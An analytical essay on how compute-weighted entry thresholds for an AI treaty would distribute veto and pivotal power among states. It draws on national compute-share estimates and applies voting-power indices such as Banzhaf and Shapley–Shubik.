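# Veto power and pivotal ratifiers under compute-weighted entry thresholds for an AI treaty

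## What is a compute-weighted entry threshold, and when does it let one state block a treaty?

A compute-weighted entry threshold is a treaty clause that would bring an artificial intelligence (AI) agreement into force only once the states that have ratified it together hold a set share of the world's AI computing capacity. Climate and shipping treaties have used similar thresholds based on shares of emissions or merchant tonnage, but no AI treaty has one yet. The clause keeps an agreement from taking effect without the states that matter most to it, but it can also let one of those states block the agreement for everybody. The United States, with about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, would have that power at almost any threshold.

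### From signature to entry into force

A state joins a treaty in steps. Its government first signs the text, which in most modern treaties signals support but commits the state to little. The state later ratifies the treaty, usually after domestic approval, by depositing a document that gives its formal consent to be bound with an official named in the treaty. The treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Years can pass between these steps, and some treaties never enter into force.

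Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States and the United Kingdom signed that day. The American Society of International Law pointed out that both would still have to put the treaty to their legislatures. Neither had ratified it by 23 October 2026.

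Article 30 of the convention sets a count condition, meaning a minimum number of ratifications. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, so a fifth ratification on 10 January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The European Union had ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The Union is not a member state of the Council, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states.

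No single government can keep the convention from taking effect. At least three member states must ratify it, and fifteen have signed, so thirteen of those would have to hold out to block it. Even then, other member states could sign and ratify in their place. A count condition also ignores a country's size. Ratification by San Marino would bring the convention closer to entry into force than ratification by the United States, because San Marino counts towards both the total number of ratifications and the member-state minimum, while the United States counts only towards the total.

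A share threshold sets the minimum share, q, of some resource that the ratifying states must together hold, regardless of their number. Drafters can use it alone or combine it with a count condition to make a double trigger. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a double trigger whose share condition used carbon dioxide emissions.

### Why a drafter might weight states by compute

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish the total number of arithmetic operations a task takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), from the speed at which hardware performs them, measured in FLOP per second. A state's weight under an entry threshold has to be based on speed, since it measures what the state could do with its machines. A convenient unit is the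 H100-equivalent, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define as 989 trillion operations per second, the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip at 16-bit precision. A state's compute share, w, is its number of H100-equivalents divided by the world total.

The case for weighting ratifications by compute is that a treaty may achieve little if the states able to build advanced AI stay out. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted a treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. In 2025 they roughly estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple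 of years. The estimates are rough, but it is hard to dispute that a hundred ratifications from states without large data centres would not delay such AI. Those hundred states could bring a treaty into force under a count condition, but not under a share threshold of 50 percent.

Chips also suit a formula. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Compute is harder to divide among states than that phrase suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, which leaves 3.36 million, about 17 percent, with smaller and unknown owners. In a separate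 study of large sites only, it identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the chips.

A drafter would have to decide whether a chip counts toward the state where its owner is headquartered or the state where the chip is located. Public data support the first choice much better than the second. Because a sixth of the stock is in doubt, a state whose share was close to the veto threshold could dispute how that share was calculated.

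A deeper objection is that compute may not remain the right thing to count. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs a vast data centre today would need a ninth of the computation in two years. States with few chips could then do what the treaty forbids, even though their absence would barely have affected whether the threshold was met. A high compute share among the ratifiers is therefore good evidence that a treaty covers the present leaders, but weaker evidence that it covers the states that come after them.

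In most of the AI policy proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, "compute threshold" means a limit on the computation in a single training run, anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a developer faces extra rules or a ban. Unlike an entry threshold, which determines whether a treaty enters into force, this limit determines which AI models the treaty covers.

### The veto rule

Let the shares of all states add up to 1. If a state with share w stays out and every other state ratifies, the ratifiers hold 1 − w between them. The treaty cannot take effect if that sum falls short of the threshold:

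1 − w < q, or, rearranged, w > 1 − q.

If a treaty enters into force once states with at least a share q of the compute have ratified it, a state can block it alone exactly when its own share is greater than 1 − q. Such a state is called a veto state. At a threshold of 80 percent, for example, the treaty can enter into force without states that together hold 20 percent of the compute, but not without a state that holds more than 20 percent. If the clause requires "more than" q instead of "at least" q, a state with exactly 1 − q can also block the treaty.

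A state is sufficient if its share alone meets the threshold (w ≥ q). A state can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa. For example, suppose that three states, A, B and C, hold 60, 25 and 15 percent of the compute.

At a threshold of 55 percent, state A can bring the treaty into force alone and can also block it. A has 60 percent of the compute, which meets the threshold, while B and C together have only 40 percent. B's and C's decisions therefore don't affect whether the treaty takes effect.

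If the threshold drops to 35 percent, A loses its veto because B and C together hold 40 percent. A can still bring the treaty into force alone. But if A refuses, B, with 25 percent, and C, with 15 percent, must both ratify to reach the threshold, so either can block the treaty. This is a conditional veto, a power to block that a state gains only because another state has already refused.

| Threshold (percent) | Allowance for absentees | Veto states | Sufficient states | Smallest groups that can bring the treaty into force |
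|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 65 | none | A | A alone; B with C |
| 55 | 45 | A | A | A alone |
| 70 | 30 | A | none | A with B; A with C |
| 80 | 20 | A and B | none | A with B |
| 90 | 10 | A, B and C | none | all three |

As the threshold rises, more states gain a veto, and A can no longer bring the treaty into force alone once the threshold exceeds A's 60 percent share of compute. Only a state with more than half of all compute can be both necessary and sufficient for entry into force. If its share is w and the threshold is q, it is necessary when w > 1 − q and sufficient when w ≥ q, and adding these inequalities gives 2w > 1.

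A state gains a conditional veto when other states' refusals use up enough of the allowance. If the states that have refused hold a total share r, then 1 − q − r is left, and any remaining state with a larger share can block the treaty. With a 70 percent threshold in the example, the allowance is 30 percent. Once B refuses, 5 percent is left, so C can block with its 15 percent. If the refusals exceed the allowance, the treaty cannot enter into force unless a state that refused reverses its decision. Russia gained a conditional veto over the Kyoto Protocol after the United States declined to ratify.

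The pivotal ratifier is the state whose ratification carries the total over the threshold, so its identity depends on the order of joining. At 70 percent, if A ratifies first and C second, the total goes from 60 to 75 and C is pivotal. If C ratifies first and A second, the total goes from 15 to 75 and A is pivotal. A has a veto in both cases, but C does not, because B could ratify in its place. A pivotal state without a veto is therefore in a weak position to ask for concessions, unless other states have refused to ratify and left it without a substitute.

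Adding a count condition does not remove a veto, because a double trigger requires both conditions and a state that can block either one can block the treaty. It does stop a state with enough compute to meet the threshold from bringing the treaty into force alone. With a 55 percent threshold and a minimum of two ratifications, A could still block the treaty, but it would need B or C to ratify as well for the treaty to enter into force. If B refused, C would gain a conditional veto, regardless of its 15 percent share of the compute, because the treaty would need C's ratification to reach two.

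### Entry and voting clauses in AI treaty drafts

Most of the fuller treaties that researchers have drafted to restrain AI have a simple entry clause or none. One example, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. It would ban AI systems above a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it. No government could block it, but two states with no large data centres could bring it into force, and it would then bind only them.

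The MIRI draft has fifteen articles and sets no conditions for entry into force, even though several of its deadlines run from the date it enters into force. Parties would have 120 days from then to move their larger chip clusters into monitored facilities, and a first review conference would follow after three years. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, which covers the draft article by article, mentions no entry conditions either. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without an entry clause takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have consented to be bound, so each of them effectively has a veto. MIRI frames its draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later. If those two negotiated it alone, only they would have a veto.

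The United States and China would also hold vetoes after the treaty entered into force. They would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which would decide by consensus on the budget, general policy and short-notice inspections. Each Council member could also veto decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. In an emergency, that body's director could change certain limits without the Council, but for no more than thirty days. Amendments would take effect when the Council agreed on them, and other parties could only recommend them. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere among the parties would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

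Scher and colleagues defend this with arguments similar to those for a compute weight. They say that no agreement is viable without both countries and that a small Council can react quickly. They expect negotiation to settle which other states might join the Council. A seat on the Council gives a state much more power than an entry threshold can, because its veto lasts as long as the agreement does, while a veto over entry into force ends once its holder ratifies.

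No known AI treaty text weights ratifications by compute, including these two drafts and the Council of Europe's convention, so the rule is hypothetical. It would distribute power differently from the MIRI draft, which gives China and the United States the same veto by naming them both. Under a compute-weighted rule, China, with around 10 percent of compute, could block the treaty alone only if the threshold were above 90 percent.

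## Who holds frontier compute, and which states would each threshold make necessary?

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of the group's findings, puts the United States at 72 percent of the AI compute that countries have acquired since 2022 and China at about 10 percent, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares come from trade data, which Epoch AI combined with estimates of China's own chip production in a database released on 27 October 2026. Trade data can support such estimates because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, as the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explained in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

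### What the estimates measure

China's share of compute depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. China reportedly has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips and US export controls restrict their access to better ones. If a treaty counted chips instead of operations per second, China could block it at any threshold above about 82 percent, rather than only above about 90 percent.

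Older estimates add up the capacity of known installations. In the dataset of large AI computing sites from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States had about 75 percent of total performance and China 15 percent. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a US Federal Reserve note, used Epoch AI's data up to July 2025 and found 74 percent for the United States, 14 percent for China and 4.8 percent for the European Union. The sites counted hold only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and Haag warned that the Chinese figures are unreliable because China keeps much of its capacity hidden.

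Four months later, Federal Reserve economists published different figures for the same month in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026). They put July 2025 capacity, in quintillions of operations per second, at 1,401 for the United States, 359 for China, 85 for the EU and 197 for the rest of the world. Those figures equal shares of 69, 18, 4 and 10 percent. The American share is five points lower than in Haag's note, and the accompanying text describes the Chinese figure as a lower bound. All of these estimates rest on Epoch AI's data, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent counts would be.

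Customs data also have problems. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), the source of those figures, found in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* that the United States and Taiwan classify the same servers under different trade codes. Mexico also assembles much of the hardware that American buyers use, so a chip can cross several borders before it reaches a data centre. Still, trade records can help place chips by country that surveys of data centre sites miss. More than 60 very large AI data centres, some still under construction, represent only about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*.

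Few figures are available for states other than the United States and China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that Europe's share is now roughly 5 percent, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025. The Federal Reserve's 10 percent for the rest of the world includes Japan, the United Kingdom, India, South Korea and the Gulf states. Epoch AI described the roles of Germany, Japan and France in 2025 as marginal. Dividing the 18 percent that the customs data place outside the United States and China into three blocs of 6 percent each gives a convenient five-player example for calculation. One bloc is about the size of the EU's share, and the other two stand for groups of states that might not ratify together.

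None of these figures isolates frontier compute, the machines that developers use to build and run the most advanced models. Epoch AI found that the top laboratories do not use a large part of the world's AI compute. Meta and Google, for instance, run AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. The figures also count idle machines in full. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources stood idle. Each state's share therefore measures the compute it could bring to frontier AI, and may differ a good deal from its share of the compute that developers currently use for it.

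### The bands at 72 and 10 percent

With 72 percent of frontier compute, the United States has a veto at any threshold above 28 percent and can meet any threshold up to 72 percent on its own, while China has a veto only at thresholds above 90 percent.

| Threshold (percent) | Veto states | Sufficient states | What brings the treaty into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 | none | United States; also China, up to 10 | The United States alone, or other states that reach the threshold together |
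| Above 28, up to 72 | United States | United States | The United States alone |
| Above 72, up to 90 | United States | none | The United States with others that supply the rest; China is replaceable |
| Above 90 | United States and China | none | The United States and China, with others that supply the rest |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 67 percent would not require any more countries to ratify. At either level, the treaty takes effect when the United States ratifies and not before, unless it also requires a minimum number of ratifications.

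At thresholds below 28 percent, other states could go ahead without the United States. At a threshold of 25 percent, an American refusal would leave 28 percent of the world's compute among the remaining states, so they could lose only 3 percentage points more. China and each of the three blocs with 6 percent would then have a conditional veto. China would lose its conditional veto only at thresholds of 18 percent or lower, which the three blocs could reach by themselves. A treaty that started without the United States would leave out almost three quarters of the world's AI compute.

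At an 80 percent threshold, the United States needs partners with another 8 percent of frontier compute. China alone would be enough, as would any two of the blocs, but a single bloc would not. The treaty can therefore do without China only if most other states are willing to join. If two blocs refuse, the treaty can lose only another 8 percent and still enter into force, so China's 10 percent gives it a conditional veto.

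China becomes steadily harder to replace as the threshold approaches 90 percent. At 85 percent, a treaty without China would need 13 of the 18 percentage points of compute held outside the two leading countries. At 90 percent it would need all 18, so any other state with AI chips could keep the treaty from starting without China. China has a formal veto only above 90 percent, but replacing it just below that level would be harder in practice than the formal rule suggests. Above 94 percent, each of the three blocs also has a veto, so all five players must ratify.

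### How far the boundaries move

With Haag's shares of 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China, the US veto begins at a threshold of 26 percent instead of 28, and US ratification alone is sufficient up to 74 percent instead of 72. China's veto begins at 86 percent instead of 90. The result changes only for thresholds inside those gaps, so 50, 67 and 80 percent stay in the same bands.

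| Estimate | US share | China's share | US has a veto above | US is sufficient up to | China has a veto above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, customs records | 72 | 10 | 28 | 72 | 90 |
| Haag, known installations | 74 | 14 | 26 | 74 | 86 |
| Federal Reserve, known installations | 69 | 18 | 31 | 69 | 82 |

The Federal Reserve's later figures leave less margin. A threshold of 67 percent is two points below the level at which the United States would need a partner, and a threshold of 80 percent is two points below the level at which China would gain a veto. Both gaps are smaller than the five-point difference between the Federal Reserve's two estimates of the American share. The American veto is much more secure. The United States would lose it only if its share fell to 50 percent at a threshold of 50 percent, 33 percent at a threshold of 67 percent, or 20 percent at a threshold of 80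 percent.

Shares can change quickly because the stock of chips is so new. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At a steady rate of growth, and ignoring retired chips, one year's sales make up 60 percent of all the compute sold by the end of that year. If the United States took 60 percent of the compute sold next year, its overall share would drop from 72 to about 65 percent, and it could no longer meet a 67 percent threshold alone. However, the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 reported, and a full year at that rate would raise its share to about 76 percent.

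### The European and Gulf build-out

Europe 2031 expects little change by default. It projects that in 2031 China will have around 15 percent of the world's AI compute, Europe about 5 percent and the rest of the world about 11 percent, leaving the United States a little under 70 percent. It also considers a much more ambitious European policy that triples Europe's share to 15 percent, mostly by reducing the US share, which falls to about 60 percent. The United States could then still decide alone whether the treaty enters into force at a 50 percent threshold, but at 67 percent it would need either Europe or China as a partner. At 80 percent, adding only one of them would not be enough. These projections measure compute by electrical power, which makes China's share look larger because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. China's current share is 11.5 percent in gigawatts but only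 around 5 percent in H100-equivalents.

Lists of announced projects suggest a larger shift. The Federal Reserve also tabulated planned capacity through 2030, excluding China for lack of data. The United States has 54 percent of that total, the EU 3 percent and the rest of the world 43 percent. If China were included and held 15 percent of the new total, the American share would fall to about 46 percent. The United States would then lose its veto at a 50 percent threshold but keep it at 67 and 80 percent.

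That result depends on a few uncertain entries in Epoch AI's list of planned sites. A single 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi accounts for 20,000 of the 32,300 quintillion operations per second planned in the rest of the world. A rumoured Meta campus of the same size, which Epoch AI rates as unlikely, appears to supply about half of the American total. The United States would have 73 percent of planned capacity outside China without the Abu Dhabi campus, and 37 percent without the Meta campus. De Soyres and colleagues warn against treating the planned figures as a forecast.

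The Abu Dhabi campus also shows why announced projects would be poor treaty weights. It makes up about 26 percent of the planned capacity outside China, enough to give the United Arab Emirates a veto at a threshold of 80 percent. But its 5 gigawatts are little more than 1 percent of the 373 gigawatts of AI compute that Europe 2031 projects worldwide in 2031. With that share, the Emirates would have a veto only at thresholds close to 99 percent. So would Saudi Arabia, India and South Korea, which have each announced projects of between 3.5 and 5 gigawatts.

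### Owners, smugglers and tenants

The Emirati company G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, and American companies will help operate it. Counting compute by owner and counting it by location can assign such a site to different states. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) points out that neither ownership nor location alone gives a government control. The choice of counting method matters most for the treaty weight of the United States, whose large technology companies often build data centres abroad.

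Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent, which leaves about 24 percent for everyone else. Part of that belongs to other American companies, such as SpaceX, which owns the world's largest AI data centre. If their holdings came to 9 percent of the world total, the United States could meet any threshold up to 80 percent on its own. These estimates use the method set out in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which credits rented machines to the cloud company that owns them, not to the developer that uses them.

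The 5 percent share for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country. Adding that amount raises China's share by owner to about 8 percent, close to the 10 percent in the customs data.

It is hard to tell how many smuggled chips that 10 percent already includes, because the answer can depend on whose records an analyst uses. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the 10 percent excludes all smuggled chips, and these make up a third of China's compute, its true share would be 15 percent.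 China's veto would then begin at a threshold of 85 percent, and the treaty could still take effect without China at a threshold of 80 percent.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. A treaty could credit those machines to the host country by location, to Singapore by owner, or to China by user. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If the customs figure left out both, a count by user would put China at just under 20 percent, slightly too little for a veto at an 80 percent threshold.

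American policy could push China's share in either direction. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting American chips to Chinese developers through data centres abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms by 2030. Its projections range from 3 to 1, if Washington takes a transactional approach and Chinese chip production expands, to 17 to 1, if Washington enforces strict controls and Chinese production stays weak.

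If the rest of the world kept its 18 percent, the lower ratio would give the United States about 61 percent and China 21 percent, and the higher one would give them about 77 and 5 percent. The conversion is rough, because Chinese firms may rent some of the machines counted in the American figure. With a 21 percent share, China would have a veto at a threshold of 80 percent, but with 5 percent it would have one only at thresholds above 95 percent. The United States would keep its veto at 50, 67 and 80 percent in both cases.

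## What do power indices show at 50, 67 and 80 percent?

At a threshold of 80 percent, only the United States has a veto, yet China is harder to replace than a bloc with 6 percent of the compute. The veto rule misses that difference because it only identifies states that can block alone. A power index measures how often each state's choice decides the outcome, so it can also compare states without a veto. Scholars mostly calculate such indices for voting bodies such as the EU's Council of Ministers, but the same arithmetic works for ratification. *Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?* (Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin, 2005) applies it to that treaty.

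Power can differ greatly from weight. *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC*, Le Tensorer and Merlin's analysis of voting weights in the UN climate convention, gives the example of three shareholders who hold 51, 1 and 48 percent of a company and decide by majority. The largest shareholder decides everything alone, so the one with 48 percent has no more power than the one with 1 percent. If the holdings shift to 49, 2 and 49 percent, no shareholder has a majority but any two can form one, so all three have equal power. The first shareholder's share of the power falls from all of it to one third, although no holding has changed by more than two percentage points.

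From 1958 until the European Economic Community's first enlargement, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Certain decisions needed 12 votes. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the others' votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because all their weights were even. As Leech explained in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* (2003), Luxembourg therefore had no power over these decisions, although it had a quarter as many votes as West Germany with about half of one percent of its population. China would also have no power under an AI treaty with a threshold of 67 percent.

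### Definitions and formulas

In this literature, a coalition is any set of states on the same side, whether or not they have coordinated. n states can form 2ⁿ coalitions, including the empty one. A coalition is winning if its members together meet the threshold, and a state is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would fall short without it. Let T be the number of winning coalitions and k the number in which a given state is critical.

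The Banzhaf measure divides k by the number of coalitions that contain the state:

Banzhaf measure = k / 2ⁿ⁻¹

This is the probability that the state's choice decides the outcome if every other state tosses a fair coin to decide whether to ratify. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the idea to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist who proposed it in 1946 with the new United Nations in mind. Hardly anybody noticed, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. Later writers often rescale the measure so that all the states' scores add up to 100 percent:

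Normalised Banzhaf index = k / (the sum of k over all states)

Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, took a different route, from game theory. Let the states join one at a time and count every possible order of joining as equally likely. A state's score is the fraction of all orders in which it is the pivotal ratifier:

Shapley–Shubik index = (orders in which the state is pivotal) / n!

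*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives a shortcut for the counting. If a state turns a losing coalition of s members into a winning one by joining it, the state is pivotal in s! × (n − s − 1)! orders, because the members before it can arrive in s! orders and those after it in (n − s − 1)!. Adding these numbers for all the coalitions the state can turn gives the numerator.

The sociologist James Coleman wanted to separate the ability to stop something from the ability to get it started. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, distinguished a member's power to prevent action, its power to initiate action, and the power of the whole body to act. In the notation used here:

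Power to prevent = k / T

Power to initiate = k / (2ⁿ − T)

Power of the body to act = T / 2ⁿ

A state's power to prevent is the fraction of winning coalitions that would lose if it left. Its power to initiate is the fraction of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. Both fractions have the same numerator because removing the state from each winning coalition that needs it leaves a losing coalition that would win if it joined.

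Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two families of index measure different things. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman measured influence over whether a proposal passes. Shapley and Shubik's index comes from a theory about how players divide a prize, and gives each player's expected share. The influence measures suit the question of who can bring a treaty into force or prevent that, because entry into force is not a prize that ratifiers divide. The Shapley–Shubik index is more useful if states can demand something for joining.

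### The count for five players

The five-player example has 32 possible coalitions. At a threshold of 50 or 67 percent, the 16 that include the United States all win, and the 16 without it all lose because they hold at most 28 percent. The United States is therefore critical to every winning coalition, and China and the blocs are critical to none. The United States scores 100 percent on both indices and 1 on both of Coleman's measures of individual power, while the other players score zero.

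At 80 percent, where the United States needs either China or two blocs as partners, twelve coalitions meet the threshold:

| Ratifiers besides the United States | Coalitions | Total compute (percent) | Critical states |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 82 | United States, China |
| China and one bloc | 3 | 88 | United States, China |
| China and two blocs | 3 | 94 | United States |
| China and three blocs | 1 | 100 | United States |
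| Two blocs | 3 | 84 | United States, both blocs |
| Three blocs | 1 | 90 | United States |

The United States is critical to all 12 winning coalitions and China to 4. Each bloc is critical to 2, because it belongs to two of the three coalitions of the United States and two blocs. These counts total 22 (12 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 2), so the normalised Banzhaf index is 12/22 for the United States, 4/22 for China and 2/22 for each bloc. Dividing each member's count by the 12 winning coalitions gives its power to prevent, and dividing it by the 20 losing ones gives its power to initiate.

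The Shapley–Shubik index is the share of the 5! = 120 possible joining orders in which a state is pivotal. The United States has each of the five places in 24 orders. In the 72 orders where it joins third, fourth or fifth, the states before it already hold at least 12 percent, so its ratification carries the total past 80 percent. If it joins second, it is pivotal only when China joined first, which happens in 6 orders. It is never pivotal when it joins first. Its index is therefore 78/120, or 65 percent.

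China is pivotal in 18 orders. In 6 of them it comes second, after the United States. In the other 12 it comes third, after the United States and one bloc in either order. Each of the three blocs is pivotal in 8 of the remaining 24 orders.

| Measure | United States | China | Each bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute share (percent) | 72 | 10 | 6 |
| Both indices at 50 and 67 (percent) | 100 | 0 | 0 |
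| Shapley–Shubik at 80 (percent) | 65 | 15 | 6.7 |
| Normalised Banzhaf at 80 (percent) | 54.5 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| Banzhaf measure at 80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Power to prevent at 80 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Power to initiate at 80 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

China has 1.7 times the compute of a bloc but 2 to 2.25 times its power, depending on the measure, because China can complete a winning coalition with the United States alone and a bloc can't. If the three blocs merged into a single player with 18 percent of compute, it would have the same power as China with 10 percent, since either could complete the coalition and neither would be necessary.

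The figures for China also depend on the compute estimate. With Haag's shares of 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China, and the rest split equally among three blocs, the same twelve coalitions win and the scores don't change. With the Federal Reserve's later shares of 69 and 18 percent, the United States needs either China or all three blocs, rather than China or any two. China's Shapley–Shubik score doubles to 30 percent, its power to prevent rises from 0.33 to 0.78, and the American Shapley–Shubik score drops to 55 percent. The American power to prevent is 1 in every case.

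### Why the American score falls while the veto stays

The United States keeps its veto when the threshold rises from 67 to 80 percent, but its Shapley–Shubik score falls by 35 points and its normalised Banzhaf score by 45. On either index, it looks as if the country has lost a good part of its control over the treaty.

On Coleman's measures, the American power to prevent stays at 1, while the power to initiate drops from 1 to 0.6 because the United States now needs partners to bring the treaty into force. The Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the two powers, here 0.75, so it reflects the loss but does not show which power fell. The other players now have a part in completing the coalition, but they still cannot complete it without the United States.

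Higher thresholds make the gap between the scores and the veto wider:

| Threshold (percent) | US Shapley–Shubik (percent) | US normalised Banzhaf (percent) | US power to prevent | China's power to prevent | Coalitions that win (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 80 | 65 | 54.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 37.5 |
| 85 | 50 | 40 | 1 | 0.75 | 25 |
| 95 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |

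At 95 percent, all five players have a veto and each scores 20 percent. Felsenthal and Machover criticise the Shapley–Shubik index for giving five members with equal votes 20 percent each under both unanimity and simple majority voting, even though a member can block alone only under unanimity. An index whose scores must add up to 100 percent can show how power is divided, but not that everyone has become better at blocking.

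They warn against a similar misreading of the normalised Banzhaf index, which can fall for a member whose influence has risen. In one of their examples, a committee needs three votes to pass a proposal, three members have one vote each, and a fourth has none. Each of the three is decisive with probability 1/4. If the fourth member also receives a vote, that probability rises to 3/8, because a proposal no longer needs all three of them. Yet each one's normalised score, its share of the total power, falls from a third to a quarter.

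Le Tensorer and Merlin found a similar pattern when they modelled a hypothetical successor to Kyoto that would cover all countries and weight them by their 1995 greenhouse gas emissions. The United States has 19 percent of the weight. When the threshold rises from 55 to 65 percent, the American normalised Banzhaf score falls from 22.7 to 17.3 percent, while its power to prevent rises from 0.90 to 0.998. China's power to prevent rises from 0.54 to 0.94. They conclude that a higher threshold would share power more equally, but that it must not be so high that the largest emitters can block the treaty. For a drafter who worries about blocking, that limit matters more than the equal shares, because power becomes more equal here through more states being able to obstruct.

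### What governments want

In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) questioned how much power indices can explain about real decisions, because the indices either leave out what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable results. The indices also leave out procedure, especially who has the right to make proposals.

Preferences make a great difference in the five-player example. If two of the blocs are certain to refuse at 80 percent, China has a conditional veto, and its power to prevent is 1 instead of 0.33. A single bloc's power to prevent is 0.17, but this depends on China. If China is certain to ratify, the bloc cannot affect the outcome. If China is certain to refuse, the United States needs two of the three blocs, and each bloc is critical to half of the remaining winning coalitions. The 0.17 is the average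 of 0 and 0.5, weighted by the eight winning coalitions that include China and the four that do not, so it is not useful to anyone who knows what China will do.

Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, replied that the indices leave out preferences on purpose, to measure the power that comes from the rule itself, "behind a veil of ignorance". In their view, constitution designers should not tailor the rules to the views of present governments, which change with every election. A state's actual power is this basic power plus whatever it gains or loses from how its interests happen to align with those of other states.

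Their defence only partly applies to a compute threshold. Drafters must fix the threshold years before the last ratification, and governments may change in the meantime. But the Council of Ministers uses its voting rule repeatedly, on fishing, farming, trade and other issues, while an entry threshold operates once, on a single text. Pajala and Widgrén (2004) compared the Banzhaf index with three variants that include evidence about how EU members align, and found that the averages of the variants converge towards the plain index. This supports using the index for a body that takes many decisions, because alliances that differ from issue to issue tend to cancel out, but a single treaty ratification doesn't allow that averaging.

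Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, accept much of the criticism. They agree that voting weights and a majority rule cannot explain particular EU decisions, but they reject Garrett and Tsebelis's call for a moratorium on index studies because it is legitimate to ask which weights would be fair. They propose an approach that covers both uses. A player's power in a known situation is the difference between the actual outcome and the one that would have followed if that player had acted differently or wanted something different. Power before the situation is known is the average of this difference over all the preferences and procedures that seem possible. The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices are then special cases with particular assumptions about how players behave.

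They also insist on separating power from success. In one of their examples, a group of boys decides how to spend the afternoon, and the leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. He often gets the afternoon he wanted because he and his brother like the same things. Luxembourg similarly did well in the early Community because its views were close to those of Belgium and the Netherlands. At a threshold of 67 percent, an American ally with 6 percent of the compute might likewise get the treaty it wanted without having had any influence on whether it entered into force.

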